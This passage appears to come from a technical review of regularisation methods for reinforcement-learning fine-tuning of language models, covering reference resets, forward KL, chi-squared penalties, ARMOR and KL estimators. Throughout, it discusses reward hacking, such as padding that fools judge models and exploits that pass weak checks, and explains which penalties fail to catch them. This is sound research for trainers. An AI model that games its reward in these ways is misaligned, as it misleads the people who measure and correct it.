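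Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.2, and a decent answer has a reward of 0.9 and a probability of 0.5. Many worthless answers make up the remaining 0.3. The average reward is 0.65, so the push on each answer (its probability times its advantage) is 0.07 for the best one and 0.125 for the decent one. Because probabilities must add up to 1, an answer becomes more likely only if its push exceeds the probability-weighted average of all the pushes, which is about 0.077. The best answer's push is below that average, so its probability falls at first.

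In the worst case that Huang and colleagues construct, the starting model gives the best answer at least one time in six, but training then makes that answer so rare that recovering it takes exponentially many steps. A fixed KL penalty does not prevent this, because it has to be weak to allow a near-perfect final policy, and a weak penalty has little effect until the best answer has almost vanished. Resetting the reference model permits a strong penalty, because the policy has to move only a short distance in each stage.

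Their guarantee applies to models that learn on top of fixed features, and it assumes a correct reward. It could explain why a run on a checkable task gets stuck, but it cannot by itself explain the summarisation result, where the proxy rewards were similar and the true rewards differed.

### A reference that moves continuously

*EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) updates the reference as a moving average of the policy instead of replacing it occasionally. After each policy update, the reference's parameters become η times their old values plus (1 − η) times the policy's. With η at 0.99, the reference mostly reflects the last hundred or so updates. If the policy keeps moving in one direction, the gap between it and the reference settles at a constant size, so this anchor limits how fast the policy moves but not how far. If the learning rate and β are both large, the gap starts to oscillate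 and grow.

Compared with ordinary GRPO, the method raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on olympiad mathematics from 50.8% to 53.9%. A 3-billion-parameter model that answered questions with a search engine went from 29.7% to 45.8% on one benchmark. In both experiments the method also computed the penalty differently, so the results do not show how much the moving reference contributed.

### Using the reference model as an editor

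*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (Ma, Pu and colleagues, 2026) uses the reference model to correct the policy's responses. The policy answers a prompt, and the reference model rewrites the answer, with instructions to copy whatever is right and change as little as possible elsewhere. The reward function scores both versions. If the edited version scores higher, training makes the policy more likely to produce it. Otherwise, the edit has no effect.

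A reference model can do better when it edits the policy's answer than when it answers alone. When asked whether a tortoise or a hare is faster in real life, the policy and the reference model both chose the tortoise. But when the reference model was given the policy's answer to edit, it corrected the answer to the hare.

On four programming benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 33.0% with the refiner, compared with 29.3% with the DAPO recipe and 25.2% before training. Training with the refiner took 48% longer. In dialogue, the reward kept rising with the refiner, levelled off under a fixed KL penalty, and collapsed with no constraint. But that reward came from a reward model, and the policy moved steadily away from its starting point as the reward rose, a pattern that over-optimisation can also produce.

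The refiner's filter also relies on the proxy reward. If the reference model removes padding from the policy's answer, a judge that rewards padding will score the edit lower, and the filter will discard it. The filter will also keep an edit that introduces an exploit. Good program tests make both errors less likely, which is another reason to trust the programming results more than the dialogue results.

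### Reshaping the reference to favour neglected solutions

Lee and colleagues designed SAGE to make neglected solutions easier to reach while keeping the KL penalty. It multiplies the reference's probability for each response by a guide function q, so the best policy is proportional to q · π_ref · exp(r/β). The most successful version bases q on entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. At each token where the entropy H exceeds 1.2, SAGE multiplies q by 1 + 0.3 · (H − 1.2). A token with an entropy of 2.2 multiplies q by 1.3, and ten such tokens multiply it by nearly 14.

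A 7-billion-parameter mathematics model averaged 28.4% accuracy over three benchmarks when trained with SAGE, compared with 26.6% with GRPO. It solved 72.9% of problems at least once in 256 attempts, compared with 71.4% with GRPO. Removing the KL penalty instead gave a higher training reward but lower test results, at 25.8% and 70.1% on the same two measures. SAGE's gains on individual benchmarks were no larger than the variation between repeated evaluations. Proof by contradiction rose from 0.8% to 3.3% of correct solutions on competition problems, which is some sign that neglected methods are returning.

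The guide function q is less selective than its purpose suggests. It favours responses that pass through more high-entropy positions, but it does not favour the rarer option at any of them, because entropy at a given position is the same whichever token comes next. The paper's toy example gives two solutions different entropies at their shared first position, which the definition does not allow. Entropy also rises where the model restates the problem, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. Because q does not depend on the reward, it can favour a neglected exploit as much as a neglected solution, so the method is safest when a reliable check determines the reward.

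### When to reset and when to go back

A stalled reward alone does not justify resetting the reference model. If β times the current divergence is small compared with the usual difference in reward between good and bad responses, the penalty is probably not limiting the policy. If it is large, grading a sample of responses with a better measure than the training reward can show whether the policy has improved. A reset is justified if it has improved and has kept its earlier abilities. The new reference should be a copy of the checkpoint that performs best on these tests, even if it is not the latest.

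A trainer should decide in advance how many times to reset the reference. Five stages at a β of 0.3 have the same target policy as one stage at 0.06, so a trainer who would not accept the weaker anchor should be wary of the fifth stage. The trainer should also keep the original reference and continue to measure divergence from it, because divergence from the newest reference can stay small even as the policy moves far from the original. Resets carry little risk when the reward comes from an accurate check, though dropping the penalty may be simpler. When it comes from a judge or rubric, the trainer should inspect the policy's responses before every reset, since any padding in them becomes part of the new reference.

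Returning to an older reference makes sense if the current one already produces an exploit. The best choice is the newest saved reference in which the exploit is still rare, as measured by its log-probability. The policy should restart from the same checkpoint with a cleared optimiser. If only the reference changes, the policy keeps the exploit and faces a sudden penalty on everything it has learned since that checkpoint, good and bad. The reward should be repaired before training resumes, or the policy will probably find the exploit again. Going back also makes sense when old abilities have declined over several resets, even if no single stage did much damage.

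## Constraints that try to spare good deviations

A policy can get worse with training even when the check that rewards it is correct. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 mathematics model on problems with known answers, without a KL penalty. The training reward and response length kept rising, but accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American competition with 30 problems, peaked after 140 steps and then fell.

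They went back to the best checkpoint, made it the reference model and continued training with four strengths of KL penalty (β). With β at 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, accuracy still fell, but later. With β at 1, accuracy stayed stable but stopped improving. When they used the original base model as the reference instead, accuracy fell quickly. They picked the best checkpoint using the same 30 problems they used to measure the fall, so luck probably exaggerates the fall somewhat.

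### Why the penalty missed the damage

After 100 further steps, a higher β had reduced the reverse KL divergence sharply but the forward KL divergence much less. The penalty acts only on reverse KL. Forward KL averages over the reference model's samples, so it grows when the policy stops producing outputs that the reference model produces.

Suppose the reference solves a type of problem by two methods, using each half the time. If the policy drops the second method, each of its responses is about twice as likely as under the reference. Reverse KL is then log 2, or 0.69 nats, which is the most it can reach, so the penalty at a β of 0.1 is at most 0.07 points. Forward KL keeps growing as the second method becomes rarer, reaching 2.8 nats when the method's probability is one in a thousand and 6.2 nats at one in a million.

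The policy can drop a method that does only slightly worse on the training problems. If one method succeeds on all of them and another on 90%, the best policy at a β of 0.01 favours the first by 22,000 to one, even if the second works better on new problems. Huang and colleagues think something like this happened, with the policy collapsing onto "shortcut" patterns, but they did not identify the shortcuts. High forward KL does not necessarily indicate damage either, because dropping wrong answers also raises it. If the reference is right 40% of the time and the policy 99%, forward KL is 2.1 nats.

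### Forward KL with a reweighted reference

Penalising forward KL makes it costly to abandon any of the reference's responses. When this is the only penalty and β is its strength, the best policy is

π*(y | x) = β · π_ref(y | x) / ( λ − r(x, y) )

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If right answers earn 1 point and wrong ones 0, every wrong answer keeps roughly β times its original probability. With β at 0.1, a reference that is right 40% of the time gives a best policy that is right 94% of the time. Reverse KL at the same strength would allow 99.99%.

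Forward KL lets rare answers become much more common than reverse KL does. With β at 0.1, a correct answer that the reference model gives once in a million responses could rise to 90% of responses under forward KL if training finds it, compared with at most about 2% under reverse KL. An equally rare exploit with the same score could rise just as far.

*Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (Deng, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses forward KL and a bonus for varied output in a method called RAPO. RAPO also flattens the reference where the policy fails, by raising the reference's token probabilities to a power that depends on the reward and then rescaling them. In one version the power is 0.88 after a correct answer and 0.5 after a wrong one. If the reference splits a choice between two tokens 90 to 10, the split becomes 87 to 13 after a correct answer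 and 75 to 25 after a wrong one, so the anchor restricts experimentation less after a failure.

Forward KL can be estimated directly by sampling from the reference. Deng and colleagues instead use the policy's samples, which takes less computation because it requires only the reference's log-probabilities. But a method that the policy has nearly stopped using seldom appears in those samples, so the penalty for losing it is applied rarely and in large, noisy amounts.

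They trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters on about 8,000 hard problems. To test which problems each model could solve at all, they gave it 1,024 attempts at every AIME problem from 2024 and 2025. The table shows the share of problems that the 7-billion-parameter model solved at least once.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.7% | 64.6% |
| Reverse KL | 74.4% | 65.7% |
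| Forward KL, original reference | 68.8% | 80.0% |
| Forward KL, reweighted reference | 80.9% | 71.4% |

The paper calculates its headline gains using the better forward-KL version for each test. Each test has about 30 problems, so one problem is worth more than 3 points, and the results do not settle whether reweighting helps. With reweighting, the smaller model did slightly worse than the untrained model on the 2024 problems. Deng and colleagues report that their method's advantage shrinks when the model gets fewer attempts, so the method suits trainers who can sample many answers and check them all.

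### A boundary around the reference's likely tokens

In *Anchored Policy Optimization*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) try to keep the policy's probability on tokens that are likely under the reference model, without restricting how the policy divides it among them. At each position, the permitted set is the eight most likely tokens under the reference. The policy can put all its probability on one of them without penalty.

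The number eight comes from a test on 1,000 mathematics problems. When the reference model was given the start of a correct written solution, its most likely next token matched the solution 83.8% of the time, and one of its eight most likely tokens matched 97.5% of the time. If misses were independent, only 0.6% of 200-token solutions would stay within the top eight throughout, so a hard boundary would exclude nearly all of them.

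The method instead applies a pull toward the permitted set, and only when a response is wrong. Ordinary training lowers the probability of the tokens in a wrong response, and the released probability goes mostly to tokens that are already likely. Valid but neglected alternatives gain very little. For each token in a wrong response, the new method replaces the usual probability ratio with

1.05 · π(token) / π_old(token) − 0.1 · S / S_ref

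Here π_old is the policy that sampled the response. S is the policy's total probability for the other tokens in the reference's top eight, and S_ref is the reference's total for the same tokens. The advantage is negative, so training lowers the first term and raises the second. Correct responses get the ordinary update.

In Wang and colleagues' derivation, the pull on each token is proportional to its current probability, so a token that has fallen to one in 100,000 gets almost none. The pull also fades as S approaches 1, even if a single token accounts for all of S. Although Wang and colleagues call the effect "elastic recovery", the method should therefore be better at preserving alternatives than at restoring those that have become very unlikely.

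They tested it on five mathematics benchmarks. In the table, the first figure is average accuracy per attempt and the second is the share of problems solved at least once in 16 or 256 attempts, depending on the benchmark.

| Model | No penalty | KL penalty | Top-eight pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 42.7% / 70.6% | 37.8% / 72.9% | 43.6% / 73.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 Math 7B | 48.7% / 76.6% | 44.5% / 75.1% | 50.7% / 78.1% |
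| Llama 3.2 3B | 25.1% / 43.8% | 22.0% / 47.0% | 25.5% / 47.1% |

Wang and colleagues also tested the timing of the penalty separately from its form by applying the KL penalty only to wrong responses. The Qwen mathematics model then reached 46.8%, which beat the constant penalty but did not beat training without one. Removing the pull from their method while keeping the factor of 1.05 gave 48.9%, so the pull added about 1.8 points on that model.

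For the other two models, accuracy per attempt was less than a point higher than after training with no penalty. Before training, the Llama model had solved 55.1% of problems at least once, so the method recovered only a small part of what training had lost.

Useful methods outside the permitted set get no support. Wang and colleagues reply that the policy would rarely sample them anyway. The pull also doesn't discourage exploits that pass the check, because it acts only on responses the check rejects.

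### Correct reference samples in every group

ARMOR, which Huang and colleagues built in response to the failed penalties, puts examples of the reference model's methods back into the training data. For each prompt, the reference model writes four responses. ARMOR adds one that passes the check to the group of the policy's own responses, and training reinforces it like any other success. A method that the policy uses only once in a thousand responses appears in about one in 60 groups of 16 responses, but the reference model can supply it far more often. The four extra responses increase the compute needed to generate text by about 25%.

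The anchor response has to be correct, because learning from the reference's wrong responses would push the policy away from the reference and make training less stable.

ARMOR also changes the ratio used in clipping to

[ α·π + (1 − α)·π_ref ] / [ α·π_old + (1 − α)·π_ref ]

with α at 0.9375 for the 7-billion-parameter model. Suppose a token in a correct response has a probability of 0.001 under the old policy and 0.3 under the reference. With an upper limit of 1.28 on the ordinary ratio, the objective stops rewarding increases beyond 0.00128. With the mixed ratio, it rewards increases up to about 0.0069. A token that the reference considers unlikely gets almost no additional room. The same change lets training push a wrong token down further if the reference favours it, so the policy can correct the reference's mistakes.

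Huang and colleagues argue that any improvement in the mixture is an improvement in the policy, since the reference part does not change. That is true if each response comes entirely from one model or the other, but the ratio mixes the models token by token, so the argument applies only approximately.

When used to continue training from the best checkpoints, ARMOR raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average on three mathematics tests from 40.6% to 45.8%, and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model's from 45.6% to 54.3%. Both models also improved on tests of science and general knowledge. AIME 2024 scores determined which checkpoints were compared, but the models also gained 2.9 and 6.4 points on AIME 2025, which was not used for selection. With a different underlying training method, the average gain in mathematics was 1.7 points and general knowledge scores fell slightly.

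Anchor responses alone prevented the collapse but led to a lower peak accuracy. The mixed ratio alone raised peak accuracy on AIME 2024 from about 37% to over 40%, but accuracy then fell. Widening the clipping range for all tokens was not an adequate substitute for the mixed ratio.

The main drawback is that ARMOR skips many hard problems, because it drops a prompt if none of the reference's four responses passes. A problem that the reference solves half the time has a 94% chance of being kept, but one that it solves 5% of the time has only a 19% chance. Periodically replacing the reference improved the results and should also bring back some hard problems.

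A weak check would cause more trouble, because an anchor response only has to pass it. If the reference model passes by using an exploit as often as by solving the task, about half the anchor responses will train the model to use the exploit.

### Chi-squared penalties

The chi-squared divergence replaces the average log-ratio with the average ratio:

χ²( π ‖ π_ref ) = E[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] − 1

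The average is again over the policy's samples. Because it has no logarithm, the divergence grows very quickly when the policy gives responses that the reference almost never gives. The table compares this divergence with reverse KL when one response becomes more likely and the others keep their relative odds.

| Change in the response's probability | Reverse KL (nats) | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
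| 50% to 100% | 0.69 | 1 |
| 1% to 10% | 0.14 | 0.82 |
| 1% to 100% | 4.6 | 99 |
| One in a million to 1% | 0.08 | 100 |
| One in a million to 100% | 13.8 | 999,999 |

A KL penalty is very small for changes like the one in the fourth row, because the policy behaves normally 99% of the time. In the earlier heavy-tailed reward example, the policy with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats has a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000.

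The chi-squared penalty is equally severe on rare good answers. It lets a response's probability relative to the reference rise only in proportion to its reward, whereas a KL penalty lets it rise exponentially. With β at 0.1 and a reward of 1, the best policy under the chi-squared penalty raises a correct answer's probability from one in a million to about six in a million.

Long responses are another difficulty because chi-squared divergence is always at least e^KL − 1. A long chain of reasoning can easily accumulate a KL divergence of 10 nats, which implies a chi-squared divergence above 22,000.

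*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a theoretical reason to accept this severity. It defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, which serves as the reference. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward below the base policy's level. The paper proves that subtracting a suitable chi-squared term from the proxy reward gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward.

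For single responses, a short argument gives such a bound. Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the reference, and let ρ be their correlation there. The proxy then equals ρ times the true reward plus an error that is uncorrelated with the true reward and has a variance of 1 − ρ². Moving to another policy can raise the average error by at most √((1 − ρ²) · χ²), so

gain in true reward ≥ [ gain in proxy reward − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²) ] / ρ

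If ρ is 0.8 and χ² is 1, the proxy reward must rise by more than 0.6 standard deviations to guarantee any improvement in the true reward, and it can rise by at most 1 standard deviation. A more accurate proxy widens the margin between these two limits, so the policy needs less restraint.

The guarantee requires a positive correlation ρ, which trainers would have to estimate by rating some of the reference model's responses. In the earlier example with three possible answers, ρ is about 0.9 when the better answer is more common than the exploit. When the exploit is more common, ρ is about −0.9 and the guarantee does not apply, however strong the penalty.

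For agents that act over many steps, it also matters what the divergence compares. A KL penalty compares the two policies' choices in each situation, while Laidlaw and colleagues compare their *occupancy measures*, meaning how often each policy reaches a situation and takes a given action there. Small changes to each action can add up to a large change in occupancy. For example, a driver who always steers slightly further right than usual soon leaves the road.

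This comparison requires training a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. Laidlaw and colleagues tested it on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation and training from human feedback. Constraining occupancy led to better true reward in all four settings, whereas penalties on individual choices were hard to tune in some. Chi-squared tended to be less sensitive than KL to the choice of β and often reached a higher true reward.

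Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, apply the same divergence to direct preference optimisation. The standard method treats β · log(π/π_ref) as a response's implied reward. Theirs combines the chi-squared and KL penalties, which adds the ratio itself:

implied reward = β · [ π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref) ]

They prove that the number of comparisons needed to match a good policy then depends on how well the reference covers that policy. Without this protection, it can depend on the worst-covered policy the model could represent. They also show that adding imitation of the reference's responses to the standard method, which amounts to a forward KL penalty, does not give this guarantee for language models.

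These results concern errors that arise because the comparisons are too few or miss some responses. If people consistently prefer padded answers, padding counts as good under the theory, and a chi-squared penalty will not remove the incentive to pad.

### Varying the penalty from sample to sample

Another option is to vary the strength of an ordinary penalty for each sample. Researchers have tested this mostly on image generators. In *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) scale the reward to lie between 0 and 1 and multiply the penalty coefficient β by it, so an image that scores 0.2 gets a fifth of the full penalty. Poor images can therefore change quickly, while the penalty grows as scores rise and exploits become more likely. They note that this agrees with *GARDO*'s conclusion.

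In one experiment, the reward measured how accurately a program could read the text in an image. Accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.92, and the images scored as high as before on a separate model of human preferences. A rival method, DiffusionNFT, reached 0.97 accuracy, but its preference score fell from 0.87 to −0.81. When the reference followed the policy too closely in one test, Zhu and colleagues' own model produced plain text on flat backgrounds. Varying β mainly made training faster, with little loss of quality, so other parts of the recipe probably did the most to prevent this exploit.

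This penalty applies in full to high-scoring samples, so an exploit cannot avoid it by scoring well, but a real improvement with the same score is penalized just as much. The penalty is weakest for low-scoring samples, which the reward already discourages.

Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Anchors Shift the Target*, vary the penalty according to whether a sample did better or worse than its group. In the methods they study, an image model moves its prediction toward a target computed from a good sample and away from one computed from a bad sample. Nothing limits how far it can move away, so many methods add a penalty that pulls the prediction toward that of a recent copy of the model.

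On good samples, this pull shifts the training target. With an advantage of 0.5 and a pull of equal weight, training moves the model toward the midpoint between the good sample's target and the copy's prediction. Cao and colleagues apply the pull only to bad samples, with a weight equal to the size of the negative advantage. A separate penalty for diverging from the frozen original model limits drift over the whole run.

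With this rule, a model trained to draw legible text reached an accuracy of 0.94 and a preference score of 0.83. A constant pull of weight 1 on every sample gave 0.61 and −0.01, and training without any pull collapsed. Applying the pull to bad samples and adding one of matching weight to good samples gave 0.91 and 0.74, which suggests that shifting the targets of good samples does some harm even when training is stable. But an exploit with a high score counts as a good sample, so only the penalty against the frozen model restrains it.

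A trainer could also use uncertainty, for example by penalising only the samples on which several reward models disagree. That would spare improvements that all the models recognise. But reward models trained on similar comparisons may all overrate long answers, so padding would escape the penalty. A good but unusual answer might be penalised because the models disagree about it. Any such rule needs information that the reward lacks, such as the result of a hidden test, to separate exploits from improvements.

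### Gradient regularisation needs no reference

Ackermann and colleagues, who suspect that exploits often sit on narrow peaks of the reward, restrain the policy by penalising steep gradients. At each step they compute the gradient g of the training loss, make a small trial move from the parameters φ to φ + εg, and compute the gradient again as g′. The update is

φ ← φ − η · [ g + (γ/2) · (g′ − g)/ε ]

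where η is the learning rate and γ sets the strength of the regularisation. The difference between the two gradients estimates how quickly the slope changes, and the additional term steers training toward gentler slopes. At the top of any peak the gradient is zero, so the method does not rule out narrow peaks. It makes training less likely to climb the steep sides that lead to them.

The method uses the same sampled responses for both gradients and does not need to keep a reference model in memory. In the mathematics runs, the update took 150 milliseconds instead of 60, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

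On AlpacaFarm, the set of general instructions used in the reset experiments, a 3-billion-parameter model trained this way beat the comparison responses 59.2% of the time, compared with 52.8% with a KL penalty and 44.2% with neither restraint. The gains over the KL penalty were only 1.6 points for models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Repeating the whole process for the 1.5-billion-parameter model suggested that the method helps most when the reward model is inaccurate. With the most accurate reward model, reference resets did slightly better.

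The results on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, are more consistent. They extend the earlier comparison of training with and without a KL penalty.

| Source of the correctness reward | Parameters | Better of KL and no penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical check | 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 56.2% |
| Mechanical check | 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 75.7% |
| Judge model | 0.5 billion | 24.2% | 41.0% |
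| Judge model | 1.5 billion | 55.5% | 67.8% |

Gradient regularisation also helped with a failure similar to the one in the ARMOR experiments. On harder, mechanically checked mathematics problems, training without restraint kept raising accuracy on the easiest problems after step 250 but lowered it on harder ones. On the hardest group, accuracy fell from 15.2% to 14.3% by step 1,000, whereas with gradient regularisation it rose from 15.4% to 16.2%. These differences are small, but the other difficult groups showed the same pattern.

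This method would not guard against a flat but wrong maximum. Padding answers, for example, could make them worse while the gradient stays small. Ackermann and colleagues did not see this in their experiments, but they warn that in such a case the method could even encourage reward hacking, and the size of the gradient would be a misleading warning sign. The method also has no term that preserves abilities the reward does not measure.

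### Matching the constraint to the failure

Most of these experiments compare one new constraint with reverse KL or with no penalty, on different models and tasks, so they do not establish an overall ranking. The choice depends on what goes wrong in a run. ARMOR has the most direct evidence for runs where the reward from a correct check keeps rising while accuracy on new problems falls. When the judge is weak, gradient regularisation is worth trying first, as long as responses are regularly inspected for padding. The chi-squared constraint is suitable when a few extreme responses could do serious damage and the trainer can accept slower discovery of rare good ones.

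| Constraint | What it discourages | What it permits | Additional computation | Exploits it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | Responses that are rare under the reference | Dropping some of the reference's methods | Reference log-probabilities | Those in ordinary text |
| Forward KL | Dropping any of the reference's responses | Large increases in rare responses | Reference log-probabilities or samples | Rare ones with high scores |
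| Top-eight pull | Leaving the reference's likely tokens after a wrong answer | Concentrating on any likely token | The reference's top eight tokens at each position | Any that pass the check |
| Reference samples with a mixed ratio | Losing the reference's correct methods | New methods that pass the check | About 25% more generation | Any that pass the check, including those the reference already gives |
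| Chi-squared | Large increases in rare responses | Moderate changes to common responses | Reference log-probabilities, or a second network for agents | Those already common under the reference |
| KL scaled by reward | Departures with high scores | Departures with low scores | Almost none beyond ordinary KL | Those close to the reference |
| Pull on bad samples only | Runaway changes in response to bad samples | Full learning from good samples | Predictions from a recent copy of the policy | Any with a positive advantage |
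| Gradient regularisation | Steep routes to a high reward | Large departures along gentle slopes | A second gradient at each step | Those on flat maxima |

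## Computing the penalty, setting its strength and choosing its tokens

Nobody can compute the KL divergence between two language models exactly, because it is an average over every response the policy could write. Trainers estimate it from the responses already sampled for training. They must choose the estimate carefully, because two estimates with the same average can push the policy in opposite directions.

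### Three estimators and two places to put them

For a token that the policy has sampled, let ℓ be the log-ratio log π − log π_ref, given the text so far. The three common estimators take their names from a blog post by the researcher John Schulman:

k1 = ℓ

k2 = ℓ² / 2

k3 = e^(−ℓ) − 1 + ℓ

The average of k1 is the KL divergence by definition, but k1 is noisy and can be negative for a single token. k3 reduces the noise by adding e^(−ℓ) − 1 to k1. This doesn't change the average, because the added term averages to zero over the policy's samples. k2 is an approximation that works well when the two models are close.

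A trainer can put the estimate in the reward or in the loss, which is the formula that the training software minimises. In the reward, the estimate is a number subtracted from the score, and training makes tokens that lead to lower scores less likely. If the estimate is in the loss, the software differentiates it directly with respect to the model's parameters. Early work on human preferences used k1 in the reward. *DeepSeekMath* put k3 in the loss, and many open-source implementations did the same.

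Suppose the next token can only be A or B. The policy gives A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2, while the reference gives each 0.5. The reverse KL divergence is 0.8 · log 1.6 + 0.2 · log 0.4 = 0.193 nats. The last two columns of the table give the average gradient of the penalty with respect to A's logit, the raw score the model converts into A's probability. The correct value is 0.222. Because it is positive, minimizing the penalty lowers A's probability toward 0.5.

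| Estimator | Value for A | Value for B | Average | Gradient in the loss | Gradient in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.470 | −0.916 | 0.193 | 0 | 0.222 |
| k2 | 0.110 | 0.420 | 0.172 | 0.222 | −0.050 |
| k3 | 0.095 | 0.584 | 0.193 | 0.300 | −0.078 |

Adding k1 to the loss has no effect on average. Training can reduce a sampled token's log-ratio only by making that token less likely, and it does this for every sampled token. Over many samples, these updates cancel out and leave only noise.

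When k3 is used as a penalty in the reward, it pushes the policy away from the reference. The policy already produces B less often than the reference does, but B's penalty is about six times A's, so training makes B even rarer. k2 has the same problem. k1 avoids this because its value for B is negative, so the penalty becomes a bonus for producing B.

In the loss, k2 gives the correct gradient even though its average is wrong. k3 has the right average, but its gradient of 0.300 is that of forward KL. Tang and Munos (2025) prove in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that this holds in general for a single choice like this one. They call k3's pull toward the reference "completely incidental", because it comes entirely from the part added to reduce noise. Doubling that part would double the pull but leave the average at 0.193.

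Many recipes that were meant to use reverse KL therefore train with something closer to forward KL, which other researchers choose deliberately. If a token has become 1,000 times as likely as under the reference, the correct gradient weights it by its log-ratio ℓ, which is 6.9. With k3 in the loss, the weight is 1 − e^(−ℓ), or 0.999, and it can never exceed 1. If a token has become 1,000 times rarer, the correct weight is −6.9 and k3's is −999. So k3 in the loss pushes back only weakly each time the policy samples a token that training has made much more likely, including one that is part of an exploit. It pushes back very strongly on a token that has become much rarer, in the few cases where the policy still samples it.

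### Early tokens and later divergence

Each token in a response affects the ones that follow. Suppose the policy and the reference both start with one of two words, each with equal probability. After one word, the policy continues as the reference would, but after the other, its continuation diverges from the reference's by 4 nats. The divergence over whole responses is then 2 nats, and training can reduce it either by changing the divergent continuation or by making the word that leads to it less likely.

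A penalty in the loss usually treats each token separately. If the trained model and the reference agree on a response's opening word but differ on what follows, the penalty acts only on the later tokens. Tang and Munos show that even with the correct gradient for each token, such a loss gives only part of the gradient for the whole response. To get the rest, each token's weight has to include the log-ratios of all the tokens after it. Putting k1 in the reward does this automatically, because every token is credited with the response's total score.

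### Training with each combination

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested k1 and k3 in both places. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on mechanically checked mathematics problems, using β values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.

| Combination | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Stable, with the best results of the four |
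| k3 in the loss | Stable, with lower scores |
| k1 in the loss | Unstable in several runs, otherwise similar to no penalty |
| k3 in the reward | Partial or complete collapse at every β |

At a β of 0.05, putting k1 in the reward instead of k3 in the loss gave the Qwen model relative gains of 6% on mathematics and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology. The Llama model's relative gains were larger on mathematics (16%) than on the sciences (4%). Shah and colleagues measured forward KL and the variety of the outputs during training but could not explain the gap from these measurements.

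Using the same estimate in both places also gives the correct gradient on fresh samples. In the two-token table, k3's two gradients add up to 0.222. A shorter test with the Qwen model was consistent with this, since k3 did better in both places than in the loss alone.

These results matter only if the trainer wants a penalty. In both stable combinations, a smaller β gave better scores. On a separate code-reasoning task, the best run had no penalty.

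### Why the best combination can collapse under GRPO

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, seem to contradict this result. They trained Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 30 billion parameters on mathematics, and putting the penalty in the reward made all three collapse. The results probably differ because standard GRPO divides each group's scores by their standard deviation, whereas the methods Shah and colleagues used do not.

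The problem is clearest when all the responses to a prompt are correct. Their rewards are equal, so they give ordinary GRPO no training signal. Suppose the penalty is added to the reward with a β of 0.01, and the responses' total log-ratios have a standard deviation of 1 nat. The scores then differ by about 0.01, and dividing by their standard deviation scales these differences up to about 1, as large as those between right and wrong answers on other prompts. The penalty becomes the whole training signal on such prompts, and lowering β to 0.0001 would not weaken it, because β cancels out in the division.

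Yao and colleagues instead compute the advantage from the reward alone and subtract the penalty afterwards. The weight on token t becomes

A − β · (ℓ_t + ℓ_(t+1) + … + ℓ_T)

where A is the response's ordinary GRPO advantage and T is its last token. Each token's weight therefore includes its own log-ratio and those of the tokens after it, as the full gradient requires. They use k1 for the sum, because k3 is never negative and would penalise early tokens for having more text after them.

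With this method, the largest model solved 63.9% of the 2024 AIME problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared to 51.3% with the penalty in the loss and 53.1% with no penalty. The 4-billion-parameter model did better with the penalty in the loss (46.5% against 41.1%), and the results for the smallest model were mixed. The collapses occurred at every model size, so they are stronger evidence than these gains.

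### When the samples come from an older policy

The estimators average to the right values only if the samples come from the current policy. Suppose the samples of A and B come from an older policy that gave each a probability of 0.5. The true divergence is still 0.193, but k1 now averages −0.223, although a divergence cannot be negative, and k3 averages 0.339.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) corrects for this by multiplying k3 by the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the older one. This ratio is 1.6 for A and 0.4 for B, and it restores the average to 0.193. The software differentiates the ratio along with the estimate, so the correction also repairs the gradient. A sampled token's weight in the loss becomes

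(π / π_old) · log( π / π_ref )

On fresh samples the ratio is 1, and the weight is the same as with k2 in the loss.

The correction matters most for tokens that the policy has almost stopped using. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.5 under the reference, 0.01 under the older policy that sampled it, and 0.001 under the current policy. Ordinary k3 in the loss gives this token a weight of −499, enough to dominate an update. The corrected weight is −0.62. DeepSeek introduced the correction alongside several other changes meant to stabilize training, so the model's success does not show how much the correction contributed.

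The correction works one token at a time. It does not account for the older policy having written different text up to that point, or for the token's effect on later ones. Correcting a whole response would require multiplying the ratios of all its tokens. If each of 1,000 tokens had a ratio of 1.01, the product would be about 21,000, so a few responses would far outweigh the rest.

Shah and colleagues tested the uncorrected estimators on older samples by letting the sampling policy fall 5, 10 or 20 updates behind. Training a 4-billion-parameter model on a number puzzle was unstable without a penalty. Using k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss stabilized it, but the other two combinations did not help. In a similar run on mathematics, k1 in the reward again scored higher than k3 in the loss.

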